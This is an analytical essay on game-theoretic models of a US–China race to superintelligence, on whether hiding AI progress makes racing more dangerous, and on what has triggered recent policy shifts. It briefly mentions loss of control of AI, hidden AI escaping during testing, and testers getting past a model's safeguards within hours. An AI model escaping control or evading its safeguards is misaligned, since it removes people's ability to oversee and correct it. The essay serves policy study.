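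They also show how a state could accept all this and still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, it should build. An agreement would change that only if it lowered the chance of China building one to below 10%.

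### RAND's model

In their RAND paper *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show that one model can produce either game. Two identical countries each choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects risk. One country will develop AGI and win the first prize, while the other gets a smaller prize from using the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance drops to x, which is below 50%. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, which represents misuse, loss of control or war.

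The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > shared cost.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. Suppose the first prize is worth 10, the second is worth 2 and x is 25%. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × 8 = 2. If the shared cost is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the cost is 3, they are in a trust dilemma (Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game"). Each gets 6 if both keep to the baseline pace and 3 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 5 and the cautious country gets 1. A country should then hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, a much higher threshold than one in nine.

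Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in this model however large the shared harm. Once one country accelerates, both face the full harm, so the other would avoid none of it by holding back and would lose part of its chance at the prize. Abraham and colleagues therefore expect incentives to favour acceleration until both countries recognise the same dangers and can coordinate, which would require ways to check on each other.

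The result is based on the assumption that once one country accelerates, a second doing so adds no further risk. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second might make catastrophe more likely. In the example, a country should hold back even against a racing rival if its own acceleration would add more than 2 to the shared harm.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. A country that accelerates can expect its rival to accelerate in every later round. This threat can keep both cautious if steady development brings better returns in the meantime than a joint sprint, but only if the countries expect enough later rounds. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, they can expect nine rounds of ordinary returns first, compared with only one if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when AGI seems close.

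*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Root adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of striking first, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. This suggests that countries cannot rely on repeated dealings to calm a race. But when Root also includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible.

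### A leader and a follower

The United States and China are not identical, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead. Each country either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe. Five quantities determine what it should do:

- Δ (delta) is the lead, or how much more capable the leader is than the follower. At zero they are level.
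- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and a safe loser gets 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of losing control, which both countries pay. At C = 2, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.
- σ (sigma) is technological uncertainty. The larger it is, the less the lead decides who wins.
- s is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a country that paused and 0.85 for one that raced, which means a 15% risk of catastrophe.

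If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the follower with probability 1 − P. A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by e^B. Roussel and colleagues then work out how large C must be before pausing is the better choice:

| Pausing is better if C is at least | Rival pauses | Rival races |
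|---|---|---|
| For the leader | W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1 |
| For the follower | W(1 − e^(−B))P/(1 − s) − 1 | sW(e^B − 1)P/(1 − s) − 1 |

For example, if s = 0.85, σ = 0.2 and W = 1, then B = 0.75 and racing alone multiplies a country's odds by about 2.1.

If the countries are level and the rival pauses, racing raises a country's chance of winning a prize worth 1 from 50% to about 68%, an expected gain of 0.18. But 15% of its wins, or about 10% of all outcomes, end in catastrophe, and the country then loses both the prize and a further C. The expected loss of 0.10 × (1 + C) outweighs the gain once C reaches about 0.76.

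If the rival races, a country that pauses cuts its own chance of winning from 50% to 32%. It also cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%, because a careful winner avoids disaster. That is worth the sacrifice only when C is at least about 2.16. At C = 1, these are the payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.219, 0.475 |
| A races | 0.475, 0.219 | 0.275, 0.275 |

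This is a trust dilemma, and a country should pause only if it is about 70% sure that its rival will.

If one country has a lead of Δ = 0.2, its chance of winning rises to 73% when both make the same choice. It would still win 56% of the time if it paused and the follower raced, so it pauses even against a racing rival once C reaches about 0.70. The follower's chance of winning is only 27% if both pause and 44% if it races alone, so it joins a pause only when C is at least about 1.57. At C = 1, the leader pauses and the follower races.

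Roussel and colleagues call the possible outcomes "worlds" and name four of them. In this example they occur at these values of C:

| World | What happens | Countries level | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 0.76 | Below 0.70 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | 0.76 to 2.16 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Does not occur | 0.70 to 1.57 |
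| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 2.16 | Above 1.57 |

Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, but it also covers cases where only one country would race whatever the other did. For example, with a lead of 0.2 and C = 0.5, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower races in any case, so the leader races too.

Subversion is the most difficult case for diplomacy. In the Trust world, two governments can stop racing if they come to believe each other's promises. In Subversion, the follower would race even if it were certain of the leader's restraint, so reassurance would not stop it. The leader would have to make losing less harmful to the follower, for example by promising it a share of the benefits. American officials who want a large lead over China for safety's sake should take this into account, because a lead gives only the leader a reason to slow down.

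### How far to trust the result

In Roussel and colleagues' model, which they present as a case for a moratorium, a pause doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. If both countries pause, the leader still gets P + (1 − P)(1 − W), its average payoff from a contest that somebody wins safely. Because the pause causes no delay and removes all the danger, both countries always prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

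A real moratorium would be harder to keep. Suppose that nobody wins while both countries pause, that each values this at 0.5, and that a country racing alone is certain to win. With W = 1, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so a joint pause is better only when C exceeds about 2.3, three times the original 0.76. No country would ever pause against a racing rival, because it would face the same 15% risk of catastrophe with no chance of winning. A moratorium could still hold, but only if each country trusted the other to pause too.

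The label on σ is also misleading. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so σ measures how much luck decides the race. Lowering σ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the value of C at which evenly matched countries pause from 0.76 to about 1.6 if the rival pauses, and from 2.16 to about 8.9 if the rival races.

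The 15% risk is based on surveys of AI researchers. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction, and respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. These are estimates of the danger from advanced AI in general. The relevant figure for the model is the extra danger from racing, which may be smaller. The model also treats a pause as perfectly safe. If a government believes that racing adds a risk of only 5%, the 0.76 rises to about 1.21, which puts level countries with C = 1 back in a prisoner's dilemma.

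Two of the paper's seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call in 2025 to prohibit superintelligence for now. A third author, Leonard Dung, also co-wrote *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues, so the three papers are not independent.

Governments have options besides racing and stopping. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. If caution lowered a country's chance of being first by one percentage point, the gain from accelerating in the RAND example would fall from 2 to 0.08, and even a small shared danger would outweigh it. A country therefore faces a severe dilemma over a full stop but only a mild one over safety tests. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic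 Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on withstanding whatever happens, for instance by preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow its pace.

Roussel and colleagues let countries choose only once, but countries can change course during a race. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time, and think their results may also apply to the United States and China. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and more likely the further ahead it gets. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they study. At intermediate levels, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are equilibria, and when the danger is high, only the safe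 pace is. The companies in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster, so a government that also counted its citizens' lives should be readier to hold back.

In the careful equilibrium, a company that has fallen behind still races to catch up while the leader waits. This looks like Subversion but does no harm, because only the more advanced company creates danger. A racing follower is more worrying if it could jump from behind to a dangerous, decisive system before the leader reacted, which hidden progress would make easier.

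An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), explains why companies race. A company keeps going as long as the next step would raise its profits by a larger percentage than the step's chance of causing a disaster. For example, it takes a step that would add 5% to profits and carries a 3% risk of disaster. Once the risk is greater than the gain, the company wants to stop if its rival also stops.

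### Is winning decisive?

In all these models, a country has less reason to race if winning brings a smaller advantage over the loser. In the Roussel example, if W is 0.5 instead of 1, two evenly matched countries each pause at C = 1, whatever the other does. The case for racing therefore depends heavily on whether the first country to build AGI or superintelligence could dominate the others.

*Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that racing is in a country's interest. An AI far ahead of its rivals might be decisive, but one that is only slightly better might not be, so the winner would need a large lead. Rivals could prevent such a lead by stealing the model or sabotaging the data centre. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull away but would also be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would win. An article on Lawfare adds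 that companies quickly copy and reverse-engineer each other's AI, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors.

Nuclear weapons may also limit the power of a country that wins the AI race. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that a country could disarm a nuclear power, noting that it could never rehearse the attack realistically. Even a far richer and better-armed country therefore could not safely invade a nuclear power. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe. A government might attack first if it wrongly expected its rival to gain the ability to disarm a nuclear power.

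*Against racing to AGI* uses these doubts to revise its prisoner's dilemma. It cuts the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing is more dangerous than its supporters admit, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because victory may not be decisive:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race, because racing leaves it better off if the rival races and just as well off if the rival holds back. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance, which requires racing to be better in both cases.

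The paper's case has to depend on its other arguments, which are better. A country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Governments can also change the payoffs by punishing a country that races or by sharing the benefits of joint safety research. The paper includes no recommendation for a country whose rival is certain to race whatever happens.

### The strongest case for racing

In 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, and fears that authoritarian governments would use it to conquer other countries and control their own people. He also argues that a close race would make both sides rush through the most dangerous stage of development, and that the United States could use each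 month of a lead to be more careful.

Supporters of racing also argue that slowing AI to allow more time for safety research could slow that research too, because researchers may need advanced models to learn how to control them. *Against racing to AGI* answers that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests that reveal a danger are also of little use to a country that can't risk stopping.

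The finance scholar David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the most troubling formal argument. He concludes that even a huge danger would not stop a race, though he doesn't recommend racing. In his model a race is already under way, and each country expects the other to deploy AGI if it doesn't do so first. A catastrophe would hit both countries whichever of them caused it, so the danger is the same whether a country deploys first or waits, and only the prize affects its decision. Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy AGI at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe enlarges this region because it raises the expected loss without changing the decision.

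Tan's conclusion matches RAND's result for a country that faces an accelerating rival. It differs from Roussel and colleagues' conclusion because they let the danger depend on how careful the winner is. In practice, the choice depends on whether holding back makes disaster less likely while the rival races. It does if the country might still finish first or if its restraint leads the rival to slow down, but not if the rival is certain to finish first with a system just as dangerous.

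The two arguments for racing are hard to use together. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead would let the winner be more careful, so the danger depends on who wins and how. But Tan's costs cancel only if the danger is the same whoever wins and however they do it.

Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in the essay collection that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got and may misjudge them. A faster and more open race, she argues, would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that competition already leads companies to neglect safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI improves. Kreps's proposal also needs the race to be both fast and open, but racing usually gives countries more reason to hide their progress.

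### Which game are they in?

Two countries may also each prefer that both race rather than both hold back, which game theorists call *Deadlock*. They then have nothing to negotiate. A government that expects great benefits from AI and little danger sees the race this way.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows how Deadlock can turn into a dilemma. In each round of its game, two players got 2 each if both chose unsafe development and 1 each if both chose safe development. But unsafe play built up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players could expect 59 each if they always played safe, and 68 each multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss if they never did. Always playing safe was therefore better for both once the risk passed about 13%. The experiment's main finding was that falling behind drove players to unsafe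 development. This fits Subversion, though an idealised game is weak evidence about governments.

Most of the models assume that both countries see the same danger. If the countries see it differently, the less worried government decides the outcome. If its payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock, it races whatever its rival does, and a rival that would have preferred mutual restraint then usually has to race as well.

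Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried, and that a stable moratorium may be closer than most people assume. They cite opinion polls, expert warnings, Biden's 2023 order, the Bletchley declaration and the new safety institutes. But the government actions they cite all date from 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and in September 2026 Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy". A government that saw a prisoner's dilemma or Deadlock would talk this way. The H200 sales to China fit that explanation less well, because they gave up some of the American lead. Xi has called for better measures against loss of control, which would fit a trust dilemma, but he would have reason to say so in any of these games.

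There may also be no single American or Chinese view. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country's policy results from many smaller contests inside it, and that a president who faces an election within four years may give too little weight to distant dangers. The company leaders who called for stricter regulation in September 2026 and the president who resisted it apparently put very different values on C, but a model with one American player can include only one of those values.

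## When does it pay to hide progress, and does hiding make a race more dangerous?

A country gains most from hiding progress when a rival who learned of it could easily make it useless. Whether hiding makes a race more dangerous depends on what rivals can't see. In formal models, rivals sometimes take fewer risks if they don't know how close they are to each other, but a pause is harder to keep if they can't quickly see that someone has broken it.

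### Weapons that stop working once known

A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling the enemy's missiles may stop working because the enemy can fix the weakness it exploits. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, the political scientists Green and Long (2020) examine the dilemma that such "clandestine capabilities" create. A country may lose a capability by revealing it, but can't use it to deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists.

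Most earlier scholars thought states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long think revealing them can be useful in a long peacetime rivalry, when a country wants to impress rivals it may never fight. They expect a country to reveal a capability if the rival would struggle to counter it and the country has, or could build, something else that does the same job.

American tracking of Soviet submarines met neither condition in the 1960s. The two scholars recount in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) that the US Navy had become very good at following the submarines that carried Soviet nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviet Union would respond, for example by making its submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told Moscow, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of the ability.

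The United States hid its methods more carefully than its aims. The Center for Naval Analyses' 1986 study, *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985*, concluded that official U.S. statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to see Soviet missile submarines as targets. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends that countries in general show what they can do but hide the technical details. But a rival may not believe a claim without proof, and the proof may reveal the method.

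### A model that finds software flaws

A flaw in a computer program is an extreme case of a clandestine capability. An attacker can lose the use of it as soon as the program's developer learns of it and releases a fix, which usually costs little. A government that wants to exploit the flaw should therefore hide it. If an AI model found the flaw, the government loses less by revealing the model. A rival cannot disable the model by fixing one program, and it may soon have a similar model, since followers have repeatedly caught up with the leading models within months.

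Anthropic did something like this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It published summaries of the model's test results but reported unrepaired software flaws privately, according to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026). Anthropic wanted the flaws repaired. An intelligence agency with the same model would face a harder choice, because an American hospital and a Chinese power company may run the same software. The agency would have to either publish a repair that protects both or leave both exposed.

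Revealing the model carries a different risk, because a rival may respond by speeding up. In Ding's model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. The warning contains no other information about the laboratory's progress, but dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor infers that it may be falling behind. The competitor sometimes speeds up as a result, even though it believes the warning. The most advanced laboratories lose most when that happens, so they stay silent more often than others.

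Ding doesn't claim that the Mythos announcement changed OpenAI's plans, and public records can't show whether it did. His better example is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI says it started a special effort within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The founder of the security company 360 has called for a Chinese Mythos, which hints at a similar effect between countries, though his company would profit if the government agreed.

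### Nuclear fission from 1939

In January 1939 the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published evidence that uranium atoms could split. The physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, saw that the discovery might lead to a bomb and asked colleagues in several countries to keep further results private. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and that spring it published measurements suggesting that each split released enough neutrons to set off further splits. Szilard's plan failed because it needed everyone who could make the discovery to keep quiet.

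Fission, unlike submarine tracking, would stay useful even if other countries learned about it. It was worth hiding because any country with good physicists could copy it, and secrecy could only delay that.

American physicists began to conceal their results around 1940, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, which he took as a sign of a secret bomb project. Soviet leaders also had evidence from spies.

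In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the Americans and British were much surer that a bomb was possible, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project had cost 0.4% of American GDP. Neither country knew how far Germany had got. German officials had decided in 1942 against a full-scale effort to build a bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, told Newsweek in 1947 that if he had known Germany would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb."

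Emery-Xu and colleagues cite this uncertainty about Germany as one reason the United States put speed ahead of safety. The country held its first nuclear test in July 1945, although the physicist Edward Teller and others still had some fear that it would ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations had shown this was very unlikely. But uncertainty about Germany explains the start of the project much better than it explains the test. In November 1944, American investigators had found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered two months before the test.

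### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". His government kept the real number of long-range missiles secret, so Americans could not check the boast. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of these missiles as early as 1959.

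Khrushchev hoped that the United States would give up a race it seemed to be losing. Instead, the United States built missiles faster. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only four. By 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the race might not have happened if Soviet leaders had proved their claims. They could not have, because the claims were false and the bluff worked only while the true figures stayed secret.

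Most of the American missile build-up came after officials knew that the United States was ahead. They had ordered some of those missiles before they knew this, but the earlier mistake can't explain all of them. In both this case and that of the atomic bomb, a lack of information helped start a race that continued after better information became available. A government that overestimates a rival creates factories, jobs and military plans that remain after the error is corrected.

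Some hidden programmes cause no race. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, and its rivals did not respond with weapons of their own. Open success can also start a race, as Sputnik did. The United States had given its satellite project low priority, but launched a satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their theory, so they show that each effect can happen but not how often.

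### When not knowing is safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to study how information affects a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

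A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the other teams, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at e = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If one team cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(2e). If that number is above 1, both teams choose full safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%.

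Armstrong and colleagues compare this with two other situations, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which both know everything. For two teams, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

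When a team knows only its own capability, it cuts corners if it is weak. The stronger team always wins, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both teams' capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. Openness is therefore more dangerous in the second row. In the third row, losing matters less to the teams, which lowers the risk from a close race enough to make openness safer.

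Knowing nothing is the safest situation in every row, but no government can choose it, because a country that builds AI learns something about its own ability. The realistic choice is between the last two columns, and neither is safer in general in the model. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, an effect the model doesn't include.

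Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of this set-up for two states but add luck, so the state with the higher score probably wins but might not. A number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 55% of the time at m = 1 and 77% at m = 6.

They find that risk mostly rises with decisiveness, since cutting corners is hardly worthwhile if luck will decide the race. Public information is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with high enmity (0.9) and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6. Below that, openness is safer because states that are far apart in capability can see that there is little point in competing hard. Even when luck plays no part, the difference can be tiny. For the plotted values, Armstrong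 and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5% whether information is public or private.

All these calculations assume that states know the true range of their rivals' possible capabilities. A state in these models can be unsure about its rival, but its estimates can't be wrong on average, as the US Air Force's estimates of Soviet missiles were during the missile gap. The models therefore leave out the danger of consistently misjudging a rival, and that danger strengthens the case for openness.

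### Noticing that a rival has sped up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can keep adjusting their development speed in response to each other. A disaster can happen only while the leader's AI is above the safety threshold, the steadily rising level that safety research can handle. The model has a racing equilibrium, in which both companies always develop at full speed, and a pacing equilibrium, in which companies with equally advanced AI advance only as fast as the threshold rises.

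Developing at full speed raises a company's profits at rate α (alpha) and lowers its rival's at rate β (beta), while safety advances at a fraction g of full speed. If the danger above the threshold is a constant yearly risk, pacing can last when that risk is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and racing stops being an equilibrium when the risk exceeds (1 − g)α. With invented values of 20% for α, 10% for β and one half for g, these limits are 5% and 10% a year.

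This assumes that each company immediately sees what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A company that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival reacts. If the delay is two years and safety advances at half the full speed of development, that lead is worth one year of full-speed development. The rival then races too, but the company that cheated keeps its lead and earns more until a disaster occurs.

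If companies also discount future profits at 30% a year, the formulas give the longest delay at which pacing can survive:

| Yearly risk above the safety threshold | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails even without a delay |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7.5% | About 2 years and 8 months |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Companies that believe the danger is barely high enough to justify restraint therefore need to see each other's progress quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that these companies could let an outside evaluator track their models before release.

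The paper models companies and mentions the United States and China only in a footnote, as a possible application. A government might detect a rival's training run through spies long before any release, but a military project may never release its AI, so the delay could be endless. The paper also treats hidden AI as harmless until release, which would be wrong if the AI could escape during testing.

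Faster detection does not always help. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models companies that can stop for good, but each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is very long, both may race until disaster, because a company that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time. If the companies trust each other only moderately, a shorter delay can give each a reason to wait for the other to stop first, though an even shorter delay removes that reason.

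### Do the results conflict?

Armstrong and colleagues seem to recommend secrecy, and Fudenberg and Koh seem to recommend openness, because they answer different questions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once, so it can use information about its rival only to decide how hard to compete. A team that learns its rival is close behind cuts corners on safety, and neither can punish the other later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company can respond to what the other does. Information makes a promise easier to keep because a company that cheats expects its rival to find out and start racing.

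A country could in principle know that its rival had begun no large training run since a pause started, without knowing how good the rival's best model was. That would be the most useful combination for two evenly matched and hostile countries. In practice the two kinds of information are hard to separate, because an inspector who can tell whether a country has broken a limit usually learns a good deal about its abilities.

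The case for secrecy is weaker for countries that want to agree on restraint. Being visibly close is dangerous in a race because each side cuts corners to win. If both sides are keeping to a pause, they have less reason to cut corners, and their main fear is that the other is cheating. Secrecy about capabilities makes that fear worse.

### What secrecy costs the country that keeps it

Joseph and Poznansky (2024), in *Secret Innovation*, report that scholars broadly agree open organisations innovate more, but argue that some risky ideas need secrecy. A manager in an open agency may refuse even a small trial of such an idea for fear of blame, while a researcher in a secret agency can run the trial without asking and seek approval once the results look promising.

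Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with two American projects from the early Cold War. One led to the CORONA spy satellites, whose photographs helped end the missile gap. The other was MKULTRA, the Central Intelligence Agency's attempt to master mind control, which became a scandal in the 1970s. The same freedom from supervision allowed both. An official of the US government's audit office told Congress that the office had not actively audited the agency since the early 1960s. A secret AI project could likewise try ideas that an open one would reject, but fewer people would be in a position to stop a dangerous one.

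Secrecy also keeps out people who could find mistakes. British testers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards within a few hours. A developer that let no outsiders test its model might learn about such a weakness only from an attacker. A secret system's intended users may also not understand it. Green and Long report that participants in American war games often had to accept secret weapons on trust, and one organiser called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes adds that a weapon may perform badly if its users have never practised with it.

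Secrecy can harm people well beyond the programme it protects. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet biological weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and kept to that story for over a decade. A country that hid an AI accident in this way would protect its reputation but deny others a useful warning.

Allies who can't see what a country has may doubt its promises or build their own version. When the United States cut Britain off from nuclear research after the Second World War, Britain started its own bomb project and tested a weapon in 1952. The order against foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 strengthened the case for European alternatives, a similar but much smaller effect.

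### What openness gives away

Supporters of secrecy reply that rivals and criminals benefit from openness too. Issues in Science and Technology's *How Open Should American Science Be?* accepts that China has systematically collected American research and talent, sometimes covertly, and that this can't continue, but it concludes that the only effective long-term strategy is to invest more and compete better. This argument is stronger for general research than for a finished model, because copying a paper's idea still takes skill and chips, while anyone with the weights can run the model.

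The advice to compete better doesn't work against criminals either. A government may gain by showing a rival state what it can do, since the rival may become more cautious, but it gains nothing by showing a criminal how to exploit a flaw. The sensible course is to reveal that a danger exists and share the details only with people who can fix the flaw.

Even a warning alone can lead a rival to speed up, and Ding shows that rewarding laboratories for giving more warnings could make this worse. In a wide range of cases, if the benefit of reporting rises by 50%, laboratories publish 50% more warnings and each warning is 50% more likely to make a competitor speed up, so competitors speed up more than twice as often. Adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings makes each public warning less likely to set off a race.

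Ding also gives a reason not to silence laboratories. If a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, it warns only when it expects the warning to prevent more harm than it causes by speeding up the race. Voluntary warnings then reduce the overall risk of an accident. A large enough reward for reporting can undo this, because it may lead the laboratory to publish warnings that do more harm than good.

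## What makes a country change its stance?

The United States and China have changed their stances on AI for several reasons. New models are the most likely cause of the fastest changes, while trade bargaining and domestic politics account for most of the American reversals on chips. Fear of losing control of AI may have made the two governments more willing to talk, but neither has slowed down because of it.

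### Six explanations

A new model may do something that officials thought was years away, so they have to decide quickly who may use it. If such advances drive policy, a change should follow within weeks or months and address the model's new ability, such as hacking.

A government may also react to a measure its rival has taken, as the security dilemma predicts. If so, its own measure should come later and resemble the rival's, and officials may well cite the rival's measure as their reason.

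The *capability gap*, or how far the leading country's AI is ahead of the follower's, usually changes more slowly. A shrinking gap gives the leader more reason to withhold chips and hide its methods, but it could also persuade the leader that it can't win and should negotiate. On this explanation, policy should change when estimates of the gap change, but it could shift toward either restriction or negotiation.

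Fear of losing control of AI gives rival countries the same reason to change their stance at the same time. Both should then become more cooperative and accept limits on their own developers.

Control over supplies gives a government leverage. American companies design the best AI chips, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that go into the magnets in cars and weapons. If governments use these supplies to bargain, we would expect them to impose restrictions around trade talks and lift them in return for concessions.

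Domestic politics can change a country's stance even when nothing has changed abroad. Elections bring in new officials, companies lobby, and leaders have their own preferences. If domestic politics caused a change, we would expect the people who gain from it to have asked for it beforehand.

### Triggers and delays

The delay between a trigger and a response helps distinguish these explanations. Officials need months to write a detailed rule, so if one appears a few days after an event, they had almost certainly begun work on it before the event, for some other reason.

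| Possible trigger | Response | Delay | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **October 2022 to November 2023** | | | |
| No single event | US licences for the best AI chips | None to measure | More competitive |
| Nvidia's A800 chip, designed to stay within the limits | Tighter US limits | About 11 months | More competitive |
| ChatGPT | Biden's order and the Bletchley declaration | About 11 months | More cooperative |
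| Tighter US limits | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Days | More cooperative in words |
| **January to July 2025** | | | |
| New US president | US drops the diffusion rule | Under 4 months | Less competitive |
| DeepSeek-R1 | US stops H20 chip sales | About 3 months | More competitive |
| Chinese limits on rare earths | US allows H20 sales again | About 3 months | Unclear |
| **April to July 2026** | | | |
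| Meta's purchase of Manus | China orders Meta to undo it | About 4 months | More competitive and secretive |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Trump's order on frontier models | About 8 weeks | More competitive and secretive |
| Release of Fable 5 and reports of a way past its guardrails | US cuts off foreign users | 3 days | More competitive and secretive |
| Mythos, or the US cut-off | Chinese talks on limiting foreign access to models | Up to 3 months, or under 4 weeks | More secretive |
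| **September to November 2026** | | | |
| Warnings from American AI companies | US–China deal on a dialogue and an incident channel | About 2 weeks | More cooperative |
| The US cut-off in June | China's draft export controls | About 4 months | More competitive and secretive |
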